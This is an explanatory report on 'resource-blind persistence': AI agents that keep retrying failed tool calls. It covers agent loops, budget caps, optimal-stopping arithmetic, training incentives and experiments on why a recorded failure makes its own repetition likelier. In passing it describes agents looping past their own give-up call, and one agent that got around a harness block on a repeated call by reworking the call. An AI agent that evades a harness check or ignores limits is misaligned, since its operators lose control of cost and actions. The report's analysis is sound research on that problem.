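# Why AI agents keep retrying failed tasks without tracking time or cost

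## How an agent loop runs and what the model can see of its own spending

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out and shows the model the result, and the model chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, search the web, query databases and manage inventory. Some agents keep working on an operation that has already failed, without regard to the time or money already spent or still needed. In this report, this behavior is called resource-blind persistence.

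In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash a tool for searching Wikipedia and asked which of two directors, John Schlesinger or Barbara Albert, was also a writer and film producer. They had deliberately weakened the tool so that it retrieved only the top-ranked document for each query. The model first searched for whether Schlesinger was a writer and producer, then for the occupations of "director John Schlesinger", and both searches failed. It dropped the word "director", got a third error, and then ran the identical search again.

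The model here, Gemini 3 Flash, only takes in text and produces text. It processes text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. It cannot run a search itself, so it writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, in this case a search query. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the search and determines whether to call the model again. The harness also keeps the transcript, the growing record of instructions, actions and results that the model reads at each step. When the model wrote its fourth search, the transcript already contained the three earlier queries and the tool's notice that each had failed.

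Rewording a query after a failed search is sensible, but repeating the same call with the same arguments can help only if something outside the model has changed, such as an overloaded server recovering.

### The loop, step by step

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in detail and share the same skeleton:

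1. The harness assembles the instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends them to the model.
2. The model writes a response, which is either a message to the user or a request for one or more tool calls.
3. If the response contains a tool call, the harness executes it and appends both the call and its output to the transcript.
4. The harness sends the longer transcript back to the model, and the cycle returns to step 2.

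Codex makes each request self-contained, so the provider's server does not have to store earlier ones. Information about the third attempt can influence the fourth only if it is in the transcript. If the harness measures that the third attempt took nine minutes but does not add this to the transcript, the model cannot take it into account.

The documentation for Anthropic's agent-building kit describes an example session in which a user asks Claude, the company's model, to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests and sees three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then responds that the bug is fixed. Because that response contains no tool call, the harness ends the run.

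### How a run ends

The session ended because the model stopped calling tools. Agent loops ordinarily stop this way, which leaves the decision to the model. The run can end whether or not the task succeeded, and the final message may report a fix, report a failure or contain a question for the user. As long as each response contains another tool call, the run continues, even when success is unlikely.

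The rule can keep a run going even when the model has concluded that it should quit. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, tested agents on hacking puzzles and gave them a tool for giving up. On turn 71 of one run, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls, and it called the give-up tool. On turn 72 it wrote the same words and made the same call. The agent had expressed its intention to stop as another tool call, and the run continued.

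The other way a run ends is by reaching a hard limit on steps, time, tokens or money, which the harness or the provider enforces whatever the model writes. Otani and colleagues allowed their agents 30 tool calls and eight retries after failures. Anthropic's kit lets a developer cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. A cap of two turns would have stopped the session above before the edit that fixed the bug.

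*Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, 2026), tests a spending cap on an agent writing a market survey. The cap was deliberately low, at ten cents. The platform paused the agent after eleven tool calls, before it had written anything, at a recorded cost of twelve cents. Spending exceeded the cap because the platform checks it between requests to the model, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent completed the survey for $1.83. A hard limit bounds the loss, but it stops doomed and promising runs at the same amount because it doesn't assess whether the next step is worth taking.

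Hard limits are also often optional. Anthropic's documentation states that without them "the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own", and recommends a budget as a good default for agents in production. On the platform Avilla describes, a session created without a budget has no cap and can't be given one later. Docker's agent software can cap money, tokens and working time, but its *Budget* page shows that all three caps are off by default. If no such limit covers the loop, only the model's own output can end it, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does not count that as a dependable bound.

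### What the model can see

Unlike a person, a language model can't sense that ten minutes have passed during a wait, because the text from after the wait directly follows the text from before it in the model's input.

According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model has learned from training how long tasks take people, and it can read the current time if somebody puts a timestamp in its instructions. It has no access to its own generation speed or to the time that has passed since it began writing, and it can't work these out from the task. By Garikaparthi's figures, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through a provider's interface with network delay, or 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The transcript looks the same in all three cases. Some providers now sell a single model at several speeds, which makes the length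 of the text an even less reliable guide to the time taken. As these limits would suggest, the models Garikaparthi tested estimated their own working times badly.

Tool outputs can provide some of the missing information. A test program may print how long it ran, and an agent that can run commands can check the computer's time twice and calculate how much has passed. Often this takes only a tool call or two, but the loop never requires them, so the agent or a person has to think of it. In Bolin's example of what Codex tells the model about the user's machine, the message gives the working directory and the type of command shell, but not the time.

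Spending follows the same pattern, except that the model usually has no tool for looking it up. The provider counts the tokens in each request and returns the count to the harness, the program that made the request. Anthropic's kit also gives the total cost to the developer's program at the end of the run.

Two older Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, do get a count of the tokens they have used. Anthropic's *Context windows* documentation explains that they receive a note after each tool call, for example that they have used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and have 165,000 left. No other Claude model gets these notes, and Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. The notes show how full the context window is (the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once), but not how much money has been spent.

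Most of Anthropic's newer models support an optional countdown instead. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets* documentation, a developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole job, and the model can see how many remain as it works. Information of this kind in the transcript is a budget signal. The countdown is advisory, and reaching zero does not stop the run. The feature is still in beta, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does not support it.

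Even without a running total of its spending, a model can count its failed attempts, because they remain in the transcript. Gemini 3 Flash had no such total in the Schlesinger case, since Otani and colleagues limited its prompts to instructions, tool descriptions and worked examples. But its transcript already contained three failures, including one for the exact query it was about to send.

### Two kinds of budget

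"Spending" covers two rather different things. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, separate an agent's internal budget from its external budget. The internal budget is the computation that the model's own output consumes, which they measure in tokens. If the model generates $c_t$ new tokens at turn $t$, and the run lasts $T$ turns, then after turn $k$ it has used

$$C_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t$$

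and still needs $R_k = C_T - C_k$. The harness can read off $C_k$ at any moment. Nobody knows $R_k$ until the run is over, and that is the number on which a decision to stop ought to turn.

The external budget is the money, time and stock that the agent's actions commit in the world. It usually covers several resources that trade off against each other. Lin and colleagues used data from a real business to build a simulated warehouse, in which an agent buys and allocates stock over 24 weeks while monitoring cumulative cost in dollars, time in weeks and the space that goods occupy. Buying more stock brings in more revenue but fills the warehouse. Borrowing provides cash now but must be repaid later.

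The distinction matters for limits as well as for measurement. The cap in Avilla's tutorial applies to the price of the model's tokens. An agent that rents a server by the hour, or places the same order twice because the first confirmation never arrived, can use up much of the external budget while its token bill stays small. Slow failures likewise take hours but use hardly any tokens. If a database query times out after ten minutes and returns a one-line error, forty retries take six hours and forty minutes and add a few pages of text to the transcript.

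### What retries cost in tokens

Retries weigh on the token bill through rereading more than through writing. Each time the harness calls the model, it sends the whole transcript again, including every earlier failure. Let the transcript hold $S$ tokens when the trouble starts, and let each attempt add $d$ tokens, made up of the model's reasoning, the tool call and the error that comes back. The first attempt reads $S$ tokens, the second reads $S + d$, the third $S + 2d$. In total, $n$ attempts read

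$$nS + d\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of attempts. Take a starting transcript of 20,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens per attempt:

| Attempts | Input tokens read in total | Read by the last attempt alone | Total in full-price tokens, if rereading costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 290,000 | 38,000 | 63,200 |
| 50 | 3,450,000 | 118,000 | 451,200 |
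| 100 | 11,900,000 | 218,000 | 1,386,200 |

Ten times as many attempts require 41 times as much reading. With these numbers, the two terms are equal at the 21st attempt, and after that the agent rereads more text from its own failed attempts than from the original task.

The last column allows for caching, in which the provider stores its computation for text it has processed and charges less when the same text comes again. The example assumes a 90% discount. Caching works only if the new transcript begins with an exact copy of the old one, and a retry loop suits this well because it only appends. Bolin reports that with cache hits, the computing work grows linearly with the length of the run instead of quadratically. The bill also falls a great deal, but it still grows faster than linearly if the provider charges anything for reread tokens. In the example, 100 attempts cost about 22 times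 as much as 10.

The transcript cannot grow forever, because the context window is finite. When the transcript passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction. This limits the cost of each further attempt, but it may also remove evidence of earlier failures. Anthropic's documentation warns that a summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation, and the number of times a particular command has failed could be lost in the same way.

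The arithmetic also shows how much a token countdown can differ from the usage a user is billed for. Anthropic's countdown counts each token only once, when it first appears, and Lin and colleagues likewise define internal budget by new tokens only. Over the 100 attempts in the table, such a countdown would fall by about 200,000 tokens while the harness sent 11.9 million. A model that paced itself by the countdown would be tracking a total that grows steadily, while its user pays for one that grows faster with each attempt.

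### Three candidate explanations

An agent may keep retrying because the transcript doesn't show elapsed time or money spent, so the model has nothing to weigh against another attempt. If this is the only reason, adding a clock or a running cost should make agents stop sooner.

Another possibility is that the agent can see its spending but does not act on it. The relevant facts are in the transcript, as the three failed searches were, but the model chooses its next action as if they were not. Better displays would then help little, because the fault would lie in how the model uses what it reads.

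The remaining possible explanation is outside the model: no hard limit ends the run. In Avilla's example, a coding agent retries an unreliable test until morning. Whatever is going on inside the model, this can happen only without a limit, because any cap on steps, time or money would have stopped the agent sooner. But a missing limit cannot explain why the model repeats a request. Otani and colleagues had capped both tool calls and retries, and Gemini 3 Flash still sent the identical search.

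## Theory: when another attempt is worth its cost

To call a run too long, one needs an account of when it should have ended. The theory of optimal stopping supplies one: it studies when to quit a process that costs something at every step. For an agent that has failed $n$ times, let $h_n$ be the chance that the next attempt succeeds, $v$ the value of success and $c$ the price of one attempt. The agent should try again only while

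$$h_n v > c.$$

The rule leaves out money already spent because the agent can't recover it. Past attempts matter only through $h_n$, as evidence about whether the task can be done. So the agent needs a price for the next attempt and an estimate of success that it updates after each failure. A running total of spending helps only with the price.

The cost $c$ of another attempt can include more than tokens. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) treats a sales call as a stopping problem, in which a firm can value each additional moment at the revenue it would expect from spending that time on another call. An agent that keeps a user or a queue of other jobs waiting has a similar hidden cost. The token part of $c$ also tends to rise as the transcript grows.

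A classic version of the problem is Pandora's box, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A decision-maker faces closed boxes, each with a known distribution of rewards and a fee for opening it, and wants to maximize the best reward found minus the total fees. Weitzman's solution gives each box a cap $\sigma$, which is the reward the decision-maker would already need to hold for opening the box to just break even on average. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies this to language models by treating each sampled response as a box. For an attempt that either succeeds or fails, breaking even means $h(v-\sigma)=c$, so $\sigma = v - c/h$. An agent with nothing in hand should open the box only if $\sigma$ is above zero, which is equivalent to the rule above. In practice, the agent doesn't know the distribution and has to learn about it from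 its attempts.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same accounting to thinking in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action whose value is how much it is expected to improve what the agent eventually does, minus the cost of the time it takes. A computation that can't change the agent's choice therefore has no benefit. If Otani and colleagues' search tool always returned the same result for the same query, Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing by repeating its search, and any cost made the repetition a net loss.

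If each failure lowers the chance of success, while the cost of an attempt and the value of success stay the same, an agent can decide whether to try again by comparing the next attempt's expected value with its cost. Planning the whole sequence would give the same answer. If the next attempt is worth less than it costs, every later one will be worth even less, so no later gain can make up for the loss and the agent should stop. The agent should continue if the next attempt is worth more than it costs, because making it and then quitting is already better than quitting now. Without the condition that each failure lowers the chance of success, looking only one attempt ahead could be shortsighted, since a losing attempt could lead to profitable ones.

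### A worked example

Suppose a task is feasible with probability 0.7. If it is feasible, each attempt succeeds half the time; if not, every attempt fails. Success is worth \$20 and an attempt costs \$1. After $n$ failures, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the task is feasible at

$$q_n = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5^n}{0.7 \times 0.5^n + 0.3},$$

and the next attempt is worth $20 \times 0.5 \times q_n$ dollars. That is \$7.00 at the start and \$5.38 after one failure, then \$3.68, \$2.26 and, after four failures, \$1.27. After five it is \$0.68, less than the price, so the agent should stop after the fifth attempt.

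The table shows the results when an agent follows the rule exactly but has various mistaken beliefs. The last column gives the average value of completed tasks minus the true cost of all attempts.

| The agent's beliefs | Stops after attempt | Average net gain per task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct price, correct estimates | 5 | \$10.71 |
| A tenth of the price | 8 | \$10.15 |
| A thousandth of the price | 15 | \$8.10 |
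| Starts out 99% sure the task is feasible | 10 | \$9.59 |
| No price at all | never | unlimited loss |
| Correct price, but never lowers its estimate | never | unlimited loss |

Misjudging the price of an attempt by a factor of ten costs only 56 cents per task. The loss is small because each failure roughly halves the remaining chance of success, so an agent that thinks attempts are half as expensive makes only about one more. Initial overconfidence, which researchers have measured in agents, is also tolerable if the agent keeps learning.

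The agent in the last row knows the exact price of each attempt. It values every attempt at \$7, even the hundredth, so showing it costs more clearly would not make it stop. If the harness cut it off after 100 attempts, it would lose \$17.40 per task on average. Failing to learn from failure can therefore matter more than misjudging the price. An agent that sees no cost does just as badly, but giving it even a very rough price would fix the problem.

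Some agents resemble the one that doesn't learn. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compares agents' judgments of the evidence they retrieve with their decisions to stop searching. Agents changed when they stopped if they were told the stopping rule or the cost of a call, but their decisions only partly followed their own judgments. No model given this information did as well as when the same rule was enforced from outside. Some of the models were small, with seven to eight billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the strongest current agents.

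### The rising price of late successes

Real tasks don't divide neatly into feasible and infeasible. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) proves that whenever tasks differ in difficulty, the chance of success falls after a failure, even if the agent starts each attempt afresh and its chance on any particular task never changes. Suppose half the tasks succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 10% of the time. The first attempt completes half of all tasks. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time.

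In general, if $\mu_r$ is the average chance of success among tasks that reach attempt $r$, and $\text{Var}_r$ is the variance of that chance between tasks, then

$$\mu_{r+1} = \mu_r - \frac{\text{Var}_r}{1-\mu_r}.$$

In the example, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16, which gives a chance of 0.18. The chance stays the same from one attempt to the next only if all the remaining tasks are equally hard.

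Huang then estimated the cost of retrying from recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, with a 2025 version of GPT-5. The agent had made four attempts at each of 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Huang arranged each task's attempts in every possible order, stopped each sequence at the first success, and averaged the results.

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per completion | Cost of each completion the last attempt adds |
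|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | \$0.70 | \$0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | \$0.92 | \$3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | \$1.13 | \$6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | \$1.32 | \$10.14 |

If a completed repair is worth \$5, the operator should allow only two attempts, because the third and fourth both lose money. The average cost doesn't show this loss, since even with four attempts it is only \$1.32 per completion. The rule is to compare the value of success with the last column instead.

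Within a single long run, the boundaries between attempts are less clear, but stopping at the right moment can still save a lot. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculates that perfect hindsight would have cut the cost of running Qwen3.6-27B in a simple coding harness by 75%. Stopping successful runs as soon as the patch was correct accounts for 39 percentage points of that saving, and abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeeded accounts for the other 36. Without hindsight, an agent can instead stop at the first self-test that passes, which saved 24–31% but lowered the success rate by up to 3.9 percentage points.

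### Why retries are not independent draws

In Huang's data every attempt begins with a clean transcript, whereas an agent that retries within one run reads its own failures first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes the Context-Contaminated Restart Model for this situation. An attempt consists of $T$ tool calls, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt each call goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon_0$. Once a failed attempt is in the transcript, the error rate rises to $\varepsilon_1$ and stays there. The first attempt therefore succeeds with probability $p_0=(1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ and each later one with $p_1=(1-\varepsilon_1)^T$, and the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

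$$1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

Yang fitted the model to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, three would have solved $1-0.239^3$, or 98.6%, which is 17.4 points above the published figure. The model matches the published figure if each later attempt succeeds only 11.3% of the time. Assuming eight tool calls per attempt, the error rate per call is 3.4% before a failure and 23.9% after one, 7.1 times as high.

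Nobody measured those error rates directly. Yang had one free parameter and one number left to match, so the close fit doesn't test the model. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of calls per attempt. It would be 3.7 with one call and would approach 8 with very many.

Contamination may not have caused the shortfall at all. Yang also gives results for USEagent, another coding agent, which started each attempt with no record of earlier failures. It solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had an independent 33.2% chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. Contamination can't explain this gap, which Yang attributes to hard tasks remaining hard on every attempt.

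The same explanation fits Verdent's numbers. Suppose 81.2% of the tasks are feasible, an attempt at a feasible task succeeds 93.7% of the time, and earlier failures don't affect later attempts. These assumptions also yield success rates of 76.1% after one attempt and 81.2% after three.

The two explanations lead to opposite advice when success is worth \$20 and an attempt costs \$1. If contamination is responsible, every retry has an 11.3% chance of success and is worth \$2.26, however many have failed, so the agent should keep retrying until it succeeds. If some tasks are infeasible, a retry is worth \$4.01 after one failure but only \$0.32 after two, so the agent should stop after two failures. The success rate within two attempts would help distinguish the explanations, since contamination predicts 78.8% and infeasibility 80.9%, but Yang used figures only for one and three attempts.

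Yang proposes clearing the transcript before each retry, which always helps in Yang's theoretical model but can backfire in practice. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested small models and found that deleting the failed attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as frequent, without changing how many tasks succeeded. Deleting the attempt left the model with the same text that had led it to make the failed call.

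### What training rewards

Training can produce an agent that doesn't weigh the time or money another attempt would take. In reinforcement learning, a model works on many tasks, a checker scores the results, and training makes the choices in high-scoring runs more likely. If the checker gives 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra steps, success on the fortieth attempt scores the same as success on the second. A run that gives up after three failures also gets the same 0 as one that fails 300 times.

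In the worked example, an agent allowed $K$ attempts has an expected score of $0.7(1-0.5^K)$, which rises as $K$ increases. The table's "no price at all" row gives the best policy under this reward.

Training can also distort an agent's estimate of its chance of success. If every training task has a solution, a failure in training is never evidence that the task is impossible. An agent that starts out certain that the task is feasible would keep valuing each attempt in the example at \$10, however many attempts fail. Training also gives no reward for accurately reporting that a task can't be done, unless it includes infeasible tasks and the checker rewards such reports.

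This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how any particular commercial model came to behave as it does. Training runs also have step limits, so a model that uses its steps on a hopeless approach has fewer left for a better one. Even a reward for final success alone therefore discourages some waste, but it gives no credit for steps left unused.

A penalty for waiting gives a model a reason to stop sooner. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) trains a small component to decide when a model has reasoned enough to act. Stopping at checkpoint $t$ earns a reward of $\gamma^t y_t$, where $y_t$ is 1 if the action chosen at that point matches the one the model would choose after its full reasoning, and 0 if not. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, waiting for one more checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance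 of a match by a relative 5.3% or more. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the penalty disappears. Developers can also penalize steps when training whole agents.

### What model makers advise

Developers also shape persistence through the instructions they write for an agent, and model makers publish samples for them to use. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, one sample instruction is to persist until the user's goal is complete. Another is not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens", which mentions these resources only as something to disregard.

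Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has a passage for unattended agents that tells the model to retry after errors and not to stop because the session is long. The model should end its turn only when the task is complete or when it needs something that only the user can provide. An infeasible task may fit neither condition. A companion passage partly addresses this by telling the model that if one part of the job is blocked, it should finish the rest and explain what it left out.

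The companies wrote these samples to correct the opposite fault, stopping too early. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may stop to ask a question when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1 sometimes describes its next step and ends its turn without taking it. Telling a model to persist has also coincided with better results. OpenAI's 2025 *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* reported that three short reminders, including one to keep going until the query was resolved, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by close to 20%. OpenAI gave only the combined effect, so the share due to the persistence reminder is unknown.

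Some prompting guides also advise on when to stop. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, also from 2025, includes a sample instruction to end the turn only when the model is sure the problem is solved, but it recommends stating stop conditions too and gives a sample limit of two tool calls for quick searches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends explicit rules for when to search again, and its suggested prompt ends with a space for rules on "when to retry, fallback, abstain, ask, or stop".

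Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.2, includes sample prompts that differ on whether to keep going. One, for harnesses that shorten the transcript automatically, tells the model never to stop a task early because context is running out. Another, for coding, asks the model to tell the user if a task is infeasible.

None of these samples includes the cost of an attempt or the value of success. A developer can add both, or write a stopping rule, but someone who copies only the persistence text gives the agent a reason to continue without a cost to weigh against it.

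### When persistence pays

Some failures are weak evidence about whether the next attempt will fail. When a server is temporarily unavailable or has received too many requests, repeating the same request is the right response. Google's *Troubleshooting guide* recommends doing so with a wait that grows after each try. Even for these temporary faults, Google Cloud advises no more than two retries. Google's software kits make such retries automatically, so an error that still reaches the model is stronger evidence of a lasting fault than a first failure would be.

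Temporary faults can also break the condition that makes looking one attempt ahead optimal. Suppose a data source will fail three times and then recover. An agent that looks only one attempt ahead would stop, because the next attempt is worth nothing, even though four attempts at \$1 each would secure a \$20 success. An agent that suspects such a fault has to consider several attempts together. Small models can also stop too early. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Qwen3-8B was allowed to answer without evidence. On questions whose source recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

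Difficult tasks also justify patience, because a failure on them is weaker evidence of impossibility. If an attempt at a feasible task in the worked example succeeded one time in ten instead of one time in two, the first attempt would be worth only \$1.40. The agent should still make up to nine attempts, because each failure only slightly lowers its estimate that the task is feasible. If success were worth \$200, it should make up to 36. An agent that always quit after five would then complete 29% of these tasks instead of 68%.

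A failed attempt can also improve the next one. A failed test may show a coding agent which line to fix, raising its chance of success. Huang's calculations exclude such learning by restoring the original prompt and files before each attempt. They therefore apply to starting over, and an agent that makes good use of an error message may have reason to continue past the point where starting over would lose money.

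## Token-level experiments: why a failed call makes its own repetition likelier

In all six small models that Gumaan tested, recording a failed call and its error message made the model more likely to write the same call next. An error message should help an agent's next attempt, if only by making it less likely to repeat the call. The models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. All six had been through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

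### Measuring the effect of a recorded failure

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so a researcher can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular call without waiting for it to write it. Gumaan did this at fixed points in simulated office tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. Gumaan took a correct call, such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and introduced a mistake that small models make, such as changing the tool's name to `find_contacts`. Gumaan then compared the probability of the faulty call before any attempt with its probability once the transcript contained that call and the resulting error message.

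If $C$ is the transcript before the attempt, $a$ the faulty call and $o$ the error message, the corrective gain is

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o).$$

A positive gain means that the record of the failure makes the call less likely, as agent designers intend. On the office tasks, the gain averaged −17.38 nats, where a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72. Longer calls have more tokens whose probabilities can change, so Gumaan also divided the gain by the call's length. The result was about −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became 2.8 times as likely on average.

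A gain of 17.38 nats over a whole call makes that call about 35 million times as likely, but it can still be improbable. A more telling measure compares the failed call with three alternatives, the correct call and two other faulty ones. Among these four, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

Gumaan also checked what each model would write under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Before the failure, no model would have written the faulty call. Afterwards they would have reproduced it exactly 19% of the time on average, with large differences between models:

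| Model | Corrective gain (nats) | Chance of the failed call among four candidates, before and after | Exact greedy repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.9 | 14%, then 88% | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.6 | 12%, then 75% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.9 | 1%, then 60% | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.5 | 1%, then 30% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.4 | 1%, then 25% | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.9 | 5%, then 48% | 27% |

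The SmolLM2 models produced nearly all the exact repeats, but the shift in probability is more general. It also appeared in a second experiment, on program repair, where the failed action was a whole Python function with one deliberate mistake and Python itself produced the error message. In the three models tested, the gain was again about −1 nat per token.

### Copying and meaning

A record of a failed call adds two things to the transcript: the text of the call, and the information that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, "Call recorded", which gives no sign of success or failure. Any rise in the call's probability under this neutral record must come from the presence of the call itself. This is the copying term. The meaning term is the further change when the real error message replaces the neutral one. Writing $o_0$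 for the neutral message, the two terms add up to the whole effect:

$$-G = \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, o_0) - \log P(a \mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C, a, o) - \log P(a \mid C, a, o_0)}_{\text{meaning}}$$

If the models made good use of error messages, the meaning term would be negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term. On the office tasks, the meaning term was slightly positive. Copying accounted for 83% of the rise in probability, and the meaning term accounted for the rest. Gumaan suggests that the error messages raised the probability a little because they named the tool and its arguments again. In program repair, the meaning term was slightly negative, so Python's error messages discouraged repetition, but the copying term was typically about 61 times as large.

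Another comparison replaced the error message with a false report that the call had succeeded. The error message made repetition less likely than the false report only in the smallest model, where the difference was about half a nat.

Shortening the error message to a category name, or adding the correct usage and a hint, changed the likelihood of repetition by less than 0.3 nats, which Gumaan could not distinguish from no change. Quoting the failed call in the error message, as some agent software does, made repetition 0.71 nats more likely. A second failure of the same call added 3.33 nats to the effect of the first, so an agent that has already repeated itself is more likely to do so again.

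Researchers had already found this kind of copying in ordinary text generation. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) showed that the more often a sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again, until the model gets stuck repeating it. In the same year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, components inside a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Once a model has written `find_contacts(` a second time, an induction head would make it more likely to complete the call as before. The same tendency is useful when an agent needs to reuse a file name exactly. Gumaan proposes induction heads as the cause of the repetition, but measured only probabilities and did not examine the heads themselves.

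### Changing what the transcript contains

If the text of the failed call causes most of the repetition, the harness can leave it out. Gumaan replaced each failed call with a short description, such as that an attempt to use `find_contact` had failed because of an unrecognized argument name. This removed 76% of the effect, bringing the average gain from −17.38 to about −4.1 nats, and exact greedy repeats almost disappeared. A bare note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from omitting the call, and the wording of the description mattered little.

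Instructing the model not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability of a repeat by only 0.07 nats, again too little to distinguish from zero. The instruction leaves the text of the failed call in the transcript, where the model can still copy it.

Gumaan tested how these changes affect a working agent by letting one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own calls on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six calls per task.

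| What the harness did after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also had an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Kept the call but blocked the model from writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
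| Used both the description and the block | 7% | 4% | 33% |
| Deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deletion brought the 2.6-fold rise in exact repeats mentioned earlier because greedy decoding has no randomness, so the same transcript always leads to the same call. An agent that samples its tokens with some randomness would sometimes write a different call. The 80% repeat rate is close to the maximum because the first failure in a run cannot be a repeat, so an agent that makes the same failing call six times scores 83%.

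This result also limits what the corrective gain can explain. Gumaan measured that gain on constructed faulty calls that no model would have produced under greedy decoding, so copying had plenty of room to make them likelier. In the free runs, the model failed with calls it had generated itself, and keeping those calls in the transcript led to far fewer repeats than deleting them. A record of failure can thus make an unlikely call likelier, yet still help to stop the model from repeating a call it would otherwise make again. Stuck agents mostly repeat calls they generated themselves, and Gumaan did not measure the corrective gain for those.

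Less repetition also didn't mean more success. In one task, the agent converted 88 kilometers to miles, then tried to save the result with the same malformed call five times in a row. When the harness blocked that exact call, the agent kept most of it and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Across all tasks, the block reduced repeats from 31% to 8%, but the agent solved no additional tasks. The instruction had no clear effect on repetition, but the agent solved four more tasks with it, for reasons Gumaan could not identify.

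Gumaan concludes that the transcript should change after a failure in some way other than the addition of the failed call. Some evidence from robotics fits this advice. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model working on a mechanical puzzle succeeded more often when the researchers added moderate noise to its observations, but heavier noise made it worse again. According to Gumaan, success rose by a factor of up to 2.85, and the researchers traced the improvement to fewer repeated actions. One possible reason is that noise changes what the model reads even when the puzzle hasn't moved.

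### Larger models

Gumaan's main result concerns very small models, and the strongest agents run on far larger ones. Within the SmolLM2 family, the copying term fell from 21.7 nats in the smallest model to 11.7 in the largest, while the meaning term stayed slightly above 2. The larger models copied less but made no better use of the error message. A straight line fitted to all six models reaches zero gain at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time moves that estimate anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate.

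Nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on a large model. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *DeLoop*, using Qwen3-8B on programming problems that an agent solves through tool calls. At 300 points in the runs, they either kept or deleted the record of the last completed call, then sampled the model's next action eight times. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Deleting the record therefore encouraged repetition here too, even with some randomness in the sampling.

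A second test used 150 calls that the agent later repeated needlessly. The agent chose these calls in 73.7% of samples taken before it first ran them and in 4.9% of samples taken just after. By the time of the actual repeat, with more text in between, the rate had risen to 16.5%. The record of a call thus made repetition much less likely, whereas in Gumaan's measurements it made repetition more likely.

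The content of the record also affected Qwen3-8B's behavior. A note that the agent had considered a call without running it left the rate at 73.9%, but a note that included the call's result lowered it to 29.0%. However, these calls had completed, so the model already had the result. After a failed call, the agent still lacks the result and may be more likely to try again.

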